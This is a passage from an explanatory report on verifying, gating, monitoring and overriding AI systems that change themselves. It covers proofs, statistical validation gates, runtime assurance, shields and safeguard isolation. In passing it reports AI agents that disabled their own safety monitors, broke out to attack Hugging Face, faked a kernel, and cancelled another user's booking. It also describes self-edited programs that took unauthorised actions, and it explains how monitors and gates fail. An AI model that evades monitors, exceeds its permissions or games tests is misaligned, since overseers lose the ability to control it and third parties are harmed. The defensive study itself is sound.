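The solvers attempted these sizes but did not necessarily solve every problem. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The road-scene generator is large but has only five inputs, so its input can vary in few directions. VGG-16 is large and has many inputs, and fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the main track.

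Transformers are the kind of network behind current language models. The transformer problems use networks with only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and these networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model behind the coding agent whose memory weakened its refusals, has more than six million times as many parameters.

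Even with faster solvers, it would still be hard to state what to prove. An engineer can write "the label stays the same" as a condition on a network's outputs, but nobody knows how to write "does not cheat on its tests" in that form. Many of the proofs also apply only to inputs close to a particular example. A proof that a classifier is stable around one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign in fog.

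A network that controls something raises another problem, because each output changes the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition that deals with these closed loops. Small uncertainties can build up in such a loop. If the range of possible positions widens by 10 per cent at each step, it is more than 100 times as wide after 50 steps, and the solver may no longer be able to prove anything useful.

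### Guaranteed safe AI

Closed-loop verification already needs a model of the system being controlled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious version, in which an AI system has a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a weaker assurance such as a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

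For example, the specification for a robot that carries parcels around a depot might be that it never hits a worker while moving. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, and people walk at up to 2 metres per second. From top speed, the robot needs 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres to stop, and a worker walking towards it covers up to 2.4 metres in that time. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot is safe if it always brakes when someone comes within 3.45 metres, which no number of trial runs could establish.

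The guarantee holds only while the world model's assumptions are true. A worker who runs at 4 metres per second covers 4.8 metres while the robot stops, so the safe distance becomes 5.85 metres. A wet floor would increase it further. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where it can, though it need not describe the whole world. For the robot, that means assuming that people may run and floors may be wet, and accepting that it will stop more often. A cautious model is much harder to envisage for an agent that sends emails, because the relevant effects depend on what people do after reading them. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, the agent could rarely send anything.

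A specification can leave things out, just as an objective can. The robot could obey its rule and still knock over a shelf that falls on someone. Because a specification is a limit rather than a quantity to maximise, an omission does not by itself push the robot towards shelves. But the company will probably also train the robot to deliver quickly, and if the fastest route brushes past the shelves, nothing in the specification prevents the robot from taking it. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme based on these ideas, acknowledges that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. People will need to check these most carefully.

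The verifier may be unable to find a proof, and Ammann concedes that this may happen with a neural network that controls a power grid. One response is to look for a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a van's distance from the centre of its lane every second. The square of that distance then falls by three quarters every second, wherever the van starts. This proves that the van approaches the centre, so the verifier doesn't have to follow every possible path. Engineers call a quantity like this squared distance a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, an AI model can search for the certificate while a small, trusted program checks it, so a mistake by the model wastes time but does not produce a false guarantee.

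### ARIA's change of course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 proposal, led the programme when it began that year. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme was also meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through such gatekeepers.

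ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part of the programme that would have paid for specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

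It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a more worrying reason: rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get a similar model without one. Ammann, who took over when Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

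Since May 2026, the programme has focused on tools that let AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The tools are fully funded, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for further work on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

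The proofs would now mostly concern what AI systems produce rather than the systems themselves. This is narrower than the original aim, but far more manageable. If a trusted checker can confirm that a firewall meets its specification, nobody has to understand the model that wrote it. Such proofs would also make some kinds of cheating much harder. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, for example, could not have passed, because a proof would have had to cover negative numbers as well.

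Proving things about large programs is still difficult. Ammann notes that the effort required has historically risen steeply as systems get larger, and the programme is betting that AI can change this. A verified firewall would also enforce only the rules written for it. If those rules had allowed access to the shared service that OpenAI's agents could reach in July, proving that the firewall followed them perfectly would not have kept the agents in.

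## How can each change to a system be checked before it takes effect?

A proof about a system covers only the version it describes, so an agent that keeps changing would need a new proof for every change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that requires such a proof before each change to itself. The design is theoretical, but several current methods of checking an agent's changes are meant to provide part of the same guarantee with less work.

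### Proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own code, the rewards it can earn and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The searcher tries out possible rewrites of the machine's code together with possible proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

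expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code

Utility usually means total future reward, as the machine's present utility function defines it. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the searcher might find if it kept looking, so a small improvement fails the test if continuing to search has higher utility. A rewrite that passes may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

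If the parcel company's scheduler were a Gödel machine, it could not adopt a new way of ordering deliveries without first proving that the change would earn more reward. The proof would need axioms about traffic, weather and customers. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, either at all or within its limits of time and memory. He argues that this should not worry us, because humans could not do much in such cases either. But engineers often make useful changes without proof, by trying them out.

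The proof also depends on the utility function. With the on-time objective, the machine might correctly prove that shelving late parcels is an improvement.

### What a test score misses

Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use test scores rather than proofs. The tests form a validation gate, which a changed system must pass before it may run. The simplest gate runs the current version and the new one on the same tasks and keeps whichever scores higher. Unlike a proof, a score covers only the tasks tested and depends partly on luck.

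Suppose the company's agent proposes a version that is slightly worse than the current one, succeeding where the current version fails on 4.5 per cent of deliveries and failing where it succeeds on 5.5 per cent. In a test of 200 deliveries, the proposed version will still outscore the current one about 29 per cent of the time. If the agent proposes eight such versions and their results are independent, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one passes.

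*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that reusing the same test makes this worse. An agent that sees its test results can tailor its next proposals to those tasks, raising its score without improving on others.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested the higher-score rule on agents that revised themselves to answer questions and write programs. On average, 46 per cent of the changes the rule accepted were no better than what they replaced. Their gate, TRUST, cut this to 3 per cent. It keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1, grows when the new version does well on a task and shrinks when it does badly. If the new version is unacceptable, the total has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50, so a gate that requires a total of 50 will rarely accept it. TRUST varies this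 threshold from one change to the next to limit the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. This limit is guaranteed only under an assumption about how much reusing test tasks inflates the scores.

Sun and colleagues set a stricter goal, which is a probability of, say, 95 per cent that every change accepted during a run is a real improvement. The agent sees only whether their gate accepted a change, not the scores. It can still learn something from a series of yes-or-no answers, so the gate divides its allowance for error among all the series that could have occurred, which makes later changes harder to accept. Suppose the agent proposes eight versions per round, and one of them gets a different result from the current version on 400 test tasks. To be accepted in the first round, it must do better than the current version on about 230 of those tasks. In the tenth round, after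 two accepted changes, it must do better on about 260.

In 200-round experiments with a program that classifies forest cover, this gate accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements. The final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best. These results are encouraging, but the task had thousands of labelled examples to test on, and few companies have that many for their agents' work.

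When there is less evidence, a strict check may accept almost no changes. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that agents tried to rewrite themselves on six nights but kept an edit from only one. On the other nights, no test clearly showed that an edit helped, which could mean that the edits were useless or that their benefits were too small to detect.

Statistical guarantees also apply only to what the test measures. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, but it judges improvement only by a specified evaluation objective. If that objective is programming ability, the gate would not detect that an agent had become less likely to refuse requests, as happened in the misevolution experiments. The usual guarantees may not hold when an agent also produces its own data and tests. *Self-Evolving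 Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) treats whether they do as an open conjecture. Sengupta designed a gate for changes to an agent's instructions and tools, but left it out of his live experiments because it took too long to run.

### The stored permission

A change can also be a real improvement when it passes the tests but become dangerous later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that must check for permission before they act.

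Suppose the parcel company's agent checks with a permission service before opening each customer's record. With the values from one of the study's experiments, a full check uses 12 units and the action itself uses 1, so ten requests use 130. An efficiency edit stores the result of the first check with the version number of the agent's access token. Reading that number uses 1 unit, and on later requests the agent repeats the full check only if the number has changed. If it hasn't, the ten requests use 32 units. Any change to the agent's permission changes the number and triggers a new check, so the edited program passes every test.

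The company then introduces delegated permission, which lets the agent open records only while a depot manager has the right to do so. When the manager loses that right, the agent's token keeps the same version number, so the agent finds its stored "yes" and keeps opening records. The original program would have checked with the service again and stopped.

In the study, three language models edited such programs to make them more efficient, with instructions to preserve all the safety rules. They produced 72 edit histories, each with four generations of edits under full testing. The researchers then made permission depend on an upstream grant or on the resource's classification. After this change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, while Qwen3 Coder's still behaved correctly, as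 did all 72 originals. But Qwen3 Coder produced most of the lasting failures in the study's other experiments, so this result does not make it the safest editor.

Ordinary editing soon repaired the unsafe programs, but a system that picks programs from an archive by score, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, may not pick the repaired versions. To test this, the researchers ran another 48 histories using archive and selection code from that system and one other. By coincidence, 22 of these histories also ended up with an unsafe program. After 100 edits, the selection rule still chose those same 22 programs, although each archive contained a correct one. In one history, it kept choosing a program from the third edit because of its old score. That program would have scored zero under the new tests, and the archive had held correct programs since the ninth edit.

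The researchers then rescored the archives with the new tests. They also tried the programs on independent tests with combinations of events that the original ones lacked. After 60 edits, the results for the 48 histories were:

| | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
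| Rescored | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The programs in neither column took no unauthorised actions but made other mistakes, such as missing permitted work.

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, a new check on request A updated the number, which made the outdated answer for request B look current. The original tests had not interleaved requests in this way.

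### What runs when nothing passes?

A gate determines only which versions pass. The company still has to decide which version runs, which one the agent edits next, and what to do if every version fails. Zhang and colleagues tested these choices separately.

They first varied which programs had to pass the new tests. When only the program being edited had to pass, all 22 unsafe programs in the first experiment kept running. When the program in use had to pass, none kept running, even if the editor was still working from an unsafe program.

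When the current program and all its proposed replacements fail, it matters which program runs next. A common rule is to keep the current program until something better appears, so a program can keep running after the gate has detected that it is unsafe. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet to repair 42 failed programs each. In 14 cases, every version failed at the first attempt. The usual rule left all 14 unsafe programs running, while a rule that restored the original made all 14 safe. In a longer experiment, unsafe programs ran for 346 generations after full testing had begun, each time just after the tests had rejected the program and both proposed replacements.

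The obvious remedy is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version after a failure, but that version may be no safer. When the permission rules changed, the latest program to have passed every old test was unsafe in 20 of the 72 histories and wrong in some other way in 15. Rollback is older than the Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues describe an algorithm from the 1990s, also by Schmidhuber, that undid a system's self-modifications by backtracking to keep long-term reward rising.

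Even restoring the original program may be unsafe. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues introduced a requirement for receipts that no existing program met, including the originals. The only safe option was to pause until the editor produced a program that passed, which took one generation in 23 of the 24 cases and two in the other. They therefore recommend validated rollback, which restores an earlier version only if it passes the current tests and pauses if none does. Rollback cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as showing a customer's address to the wrong person.

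The choice of which program to edit next affects how quickly an editor repairs a failure. Three weaker editors started from 42 failed programs and had six generations to repair them. They left 14 programs unsafe when they edited the failed version, and only one when they went back and edited the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the same programs either way, so the choice matters less with a capable editor. Even with these editors, a safe program still had to run until the repair was ready.

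### What the checks cost

To see whether safe programs could also be cheap, the researchers followed 288 sets of matched histories for 12 generations, using the weaker editors and no change in the rules:

| Rule | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, with partial tests for three generations | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| The same, but edit the original each time | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
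| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

The 60.9 per cent figure is misleading because it includes savings from programs skipping necessary checks or permitted work. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented every violation, but some of the programs subject to the block still failed to complete permitted work.

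The savings also exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next revision, the tests cost more than the edits saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was about 63 to 65 per cent of the original program's. An agent that rewrites itself every night but does little work between rewrites might therefore cost less to run without them.

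The figures come from artificial tasks and count weighted operations, not money or time. The researchers supplied a correct original program, a complete statement of the rules and accurate tests, and the editing models never changed. When they tried similar methods on existing simulations of airline and retail customer service, the results were mixed and did not show that unauthorised actions became more frequent over the generations. The study is therefore better evidence of how particular rules fail than of how often deployed agents fail.

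The testbed was also easier than a real deployment because every system received the new rules and new tests as soon as the permission rules changed. In a real company, another department might add delegated permission without telling whoever runs the agent. Rescoring the archive with the old tests would then reveal no problem.

### Can the tests change too?

The company must be able to update its tests, but an agent that can update them may make them easier to pass. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI judges evolve, within limits, alongside the agents they grade. The system divides its search into periods and uses one unchanging judge to grade all the agents in each period. Meanwhile, it tests possible new judges against a fixed external anchor, such as a set of real decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. A new judge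 takes over only at the end of a period, and only if it does better on the anchor than the old one. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge, which prevents the kind of error that kept the 22 unsafe programs in use.

The anchor limits how much harm a change of judge can do. If the system measures each judge's accuracy to within one percentage point, the new judge can be at most two points less accurate than the old one. Small losses could still add up over many replacements. Sun and colleagues' warning about reused tests also applies to judges, because each replacement reuses the same anchor.

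The method's clearest success was in programming, where the benchmark's own tests determined the result. The best agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75 per cent for an agent from a search that used a fixed evaluation method. Other results depend on which graders are used. In mathematics, a panel of AI graders gave the evolved agent an average of 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-built system 4.07. The advantage disappeared without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08.

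An evolving judge can also correct a bias. One reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the real decisions 80 per cent of the time. However, this reward is justified only if the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which can't be checked against the anchor. The anchors in these experiments measure ability, so an agent could stop asking for permission without affecting how well its judge matches past decisions about papers.

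Checks can be more reliable in mathematics. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own methods while its benchmark also changes, but only Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, determines whether the agent has solved a problem. The agent can't edit the part of the system that runs Lean. This restores some of the certainty of the Gödel machine, though Lean checks only whether the agent's answers are correct and can't show that a change to the agent is wise.

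Most work has no proof checker like Lean, so someone has to write the grader and may get it wrong. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system in which a research agent improves itself. The system rejects any edit to the grading code, holds suspiciously large gains for review, and can roll back every generation. Rejecting edits stopped the agent from changing the graders, but it didn't correct mistakes already in them. Two graders written by the system's operator were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

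A person can also make the final decision. EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules, according to Ren and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends human approval. A new skill must pass tests in an isolated environment and then wait in a staging library until a reviewer moves it to the library in use. The guide advises against letting deployed agents change their models' parameters at all for now. Reviewers can catch harm that the tests don't measure, but they still judge a change by the conditions they know about. A reviewer who saw the stored-permission edit before delegated permission existed would have had good reason to approve it.

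## How can a running system be kept within its bounds?

Some dangers appear only after a change has passed its tests, as happened with the stored permission, so something has to catch them while the system is running. Control engineers do this with runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler mechanism monitors the system and overrides it before it leaves a safe region.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a mechanism saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times, but he could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled the plane up less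 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In that case the system overrode a human pilot. The same kind of system can override a learned program, because it checks only the aircraft's state and the command it receives, not how the command was produced.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, Simplex switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, combining the features of the first with the safety of the second.

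*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a small verified checker checks the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program has exceeded its specified time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is therefore always correct, and a fault in the fast program can only delay it.

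A steering command is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying it out. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight-control software and a secondary controller based on rules from the older 747. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

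### When must the override act?

Suppose the parcel company lets a learned controller drive a van, backed by a simple controller that only brakes. The van is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the van by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

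The monitor must therefore hand over to the brakes before the gap falls below 50 metres. It needs a small extra margin because it checks the gap at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the van covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should act on any reading below 52 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that break no rule and states that are safe. At 49 metres, the van has broken no rule because it has not hit anything, but it is unsafe because braking can no longer prevent a collision. The same is true of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that waited for a rule to be broken would act too late to prevent the collision.

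As with the depot robot, the safe distance depends on the figures assumed for the brakes and the surface. If a wet road cuts the van's deceleration to 3 metres per second every second, the van needs about 77 metres to stop. With the threshold at 50 metres, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second.

This design suits systems that keep changing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller, and that verifying it doesn't get harder as that controller grows more complex. The parcel company could retrain its driver every night. Each new version would need new trials to show that it drives well, but the argument that the van can stop in time would still hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

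### Learned controllers in flight

The US Air Force has used this approach with learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team took less than a year to go from installing the controllers to flying them in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

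Engineers left the aircraft's core safety system unchanged. The Air Current reports that it dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

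The safety pilots never had to use their own switch during the dogfights. This record is good evidence about the controllers but little evidence of how well the switch would have worked, and it doesn't cover any interventions by the automatic system.

Engineers can test an override more directly by introducing deliberate faults. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A selector predicts where each route would take the aircraft relative to the other aircraft, then chooses between them. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, tried the system with an intentionally defective network. The Assured Autonomy project simulated a defect in a Boeing taxiing system, and the monitor intervened. These demonstrations show that an override can work, but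 not how often it would fail.

Cofer also reports a flaw that a solver found in a collision-avoidance network. The network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, although it did turn away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction. A backup planner could compensate for such a flaw before engineers find it.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) goes further and claims that surprises in the learned component would have no effect on the system's safety. This can be true only of hazards the monitor covers. A monitor that checks only for other aircraft will not detect that the plane is running out of fuel.

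### Filtering the actions of a learning system

A reinforcement learning system also needs safeguards during training, because it learns partly by trying actions that may turn out badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a shield that filters out unsafe actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest.

In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second whether the valve is open or closed.

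Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time, 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, bringing the tank to its limit. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres so that the tank doesn't run dry, because once the valve closes, 3 litres could drain away before it can open again.

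A program works out these limits by treating control of the tank as a game against the environment, with 602 states. It marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then forbids any action that could lead to a marked state.

If the model of the environment is correct, the agent will never break the rules in training or in use. The shield also interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. Neither guarantee depends on how the agent learns.

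The model can be rough. It needs the range of possible flows but not the actual flow at each moment, and it can leave out the heater. But it must include everything the environment might do that affects whether the rules are kept. If the tank sprang a leak that drained 5 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer apply.

An agent that trains with a shield may never learn to behave safely without one. In one version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the usual reward, so it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Punishing the agent for choosing unsafe actions helps but does not guarantee that it will stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that the shield must stay in place after training. A company that removed it to save computing time might be releasing an agent that had relied on it throughout training.

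### What carries over to software agents

The van's monitor relied on a gap it could measure, a formula for the stopping distance and a safe action to fall back on. A monitor for a software agent that sends emails and edits databases rarely has any of these, and no single number measures how close the agent is to causing harm.

Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of a personal AI assistant asked to book gym classes. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled someone else's reservation. Zhu says such a strategy is hard to anticipate but easy to recognise as wrong once someone sees the plan.

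Because engineers can't define the unsafe states, they usually restrict the agent's actions instead. One way is least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to what its current task requires. If the gym's system had let the agent change only its own user's bookings, the agent could not have cancelled anyone else's, even if nobody had foreseen that it might. But the system must enforce the restriction. The gym's booking software showed human customers limits that it did not enforce, and the agent also used this gap to book further ahead than it should have.

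Developers can restrict what an agent can reach by isolating it, for example on a machine with no internet connection. This protects other systems only if every route out is closed, and at least one was open when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A spending limit works without any judgement about particular actions. Suppose the parcel company caps the service agent's refunds at £50 each and £500 a day. The agent may still give refunds to the wrong people, but it can't lose more than £500 in a day. The £50 cap alone would not limit the total, because the agent could grant any number of refunds.

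Time limits help mainly by creating an opportunity for review. If the risk of a serious failure is the same in every hour, seven one-day runs carry the same total risk as one week-long run, unless someone checks the work in between.

Even stopping a software agent can be dangerous. If it stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, neither database may be complete. Before the agent runs, engineers have to design a safe way for it to stop, for instance by making each transfer either finish or undo itself. They can also make some actions temporarily reversible, such as by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes so that a person can cancel them. A person can individually approve actions that remain irreversible, such as paying an outside supplier or deleting the only backup.

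### Blocked actions and false alarms

Some rules are precise enough for software to enforce. In the stored-permission study, the layer that blocked every unauthorised action worked from a complete statement of the rules.

When the rules are less precise, another model often has to judge whether an action is acceptable, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the company's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. The safeguard blocks 95 per cent of harmful actions and, by mistake, 1 per cent of harmless ones:

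| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 |

About 99 per cent of the alarms are false. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, the safeguard would have the same two error rates, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be false. A company therefore needs to know both error rates, and how common harmful actions are in its own work, before it can predict what share of the alarms its reviewers see will be false.

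A false alarm can also do harm. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it using leading AI models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests. According to CSIRO, the guardrails could not detect that the users were defending against an attack.

### Approval fatigue

If a person spends two minutes on each of the 10,094 blocked actions, the company needs about 336 hours of review a month, or roughly two full-time employees. These reviewers would find one real problem in every 106 cases. People who do this all day are likely to start approving requests without reading them properly, and the approval step then offers little protection.

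The designers of Auto GCAS faced a similar problem. One pilot told researchers that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" first, then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions", although preventing collisions was the system's purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a manoeuvre as free of nuisance only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground. Pilots could also turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option increased pilots' trust in it.

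The parcel company could likewise require human approval only for actions that it can't undo. If there are 200 of these a month, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each would need 50 hours. Permissions and spending limits, which don't rely on a reviewer staying alert, would constrain the other actions.

A reviewer who has enough time may still be unable to judge the action. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) says it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. The reviewer can still judge whether that code should have access to customer records, so it helps to ask the reviewer to approve a specific permission instead of the whole program.

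### Can a person stop the system in time?

An AI system can keep acting while a human operator responds to a problem. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and an operator takes five minutes to notice an alert, read the record and decide what to do. The agent will take 150 more actions in that time, and a thousand such agents will take 150,000. An off switch is useful against slow or reversible harm, but it may come too late to prevent a payment or a leak of private data.

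An automatic pause can remove most of this delay. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* reports that OpenAI introduced a pause for human review when its monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. The agent waits during the review, so a slow decision delays its work but doesn't allow further damage. The company still has to keep false alarms rare, because staff would be under great pressure to loosen a safeguard that paused work 10,000 times a month.

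Engineers must also decide how a paused system gets control back. Auto GCAS releases the aircraft once its course is clear of the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe other systems that wait for a human operator to reset them. Requiring a human reset seems better for an agent that has just tried something forbidden, because its instructions and memory are unchanged and it may try again.

### Keeping the safeguard out of reach

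In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. According to NDTV, OpenAI was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. The other possibility was that the models had followed their instructions too eagerly.

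A safeguard that the agent can't alter protects against both. Sha's design requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between the two. His two sorting programs run in separate virtual machines for this reason. In the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the learned controller without relying on it.

A coding agent makes this separation harder, because its job may include editing the software that contains its monitor. Engineers can run the monitor on another machine, under an account that the agent can't use, and require a person to approve any change to it. They can also make the agent's access depend on a regular signal from the monitor, so that removing the monitor would stop the agent's work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

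Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An idle software agent is usually much less dangerous than a false manoeuvre in an aircraft, so its owner takes less risk by stopping it whenever the monitor fails.

Safeguards should also use independent evidence. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of harmful actions will get past both. If both read the same chain of thought and it leaves out what they need, they may miss the same 5 per cent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a neural-network autopilot with more varied protection. A filter replaces any command that would break a collision or boundary limit with the closest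 safe command. A separate monitor checks the aircraft's reported position and can hand control to a safety pilot, who also watches the aircraft and can take over at any time.

For a self-evolving agent, the safeguard must also be outside anything its updates can change. If the parcel company writes its £500 daily refund limit into the agent's memory or instructions, a later update may weaken or remove it. Having the payment service enforce the limit keeps it in place even if the agent rewrites its entire workflow.

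## What do laws and company policies require of systems that keep changing?

A regulator who approves a learning system has examined one version of it, and it may behave differently a year later. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act includes this possibility in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

An approval, like a test result, can go out of date when the system or the world around it changes. Regulators have tried approving changes in advance, requiring a new assessment after a large change, and banning learning while a system is in use.

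All of these work best on changes that somebody notices, and gradual drift is harder to notice. Suppose an agent refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests when a regulator approves it, and the rate then falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. After a week it has fallen by 0.7 points, which an overseer running a weekly test of 1,000 requests could easily attribute to chance. If the overseer compares each result only with the previous week's, they may never raise an alarm, although the rate falls by about 18 points in six months. Comparing each result with the approved version's would probably reveal the problem within three weeks.

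### Approving changes in advance

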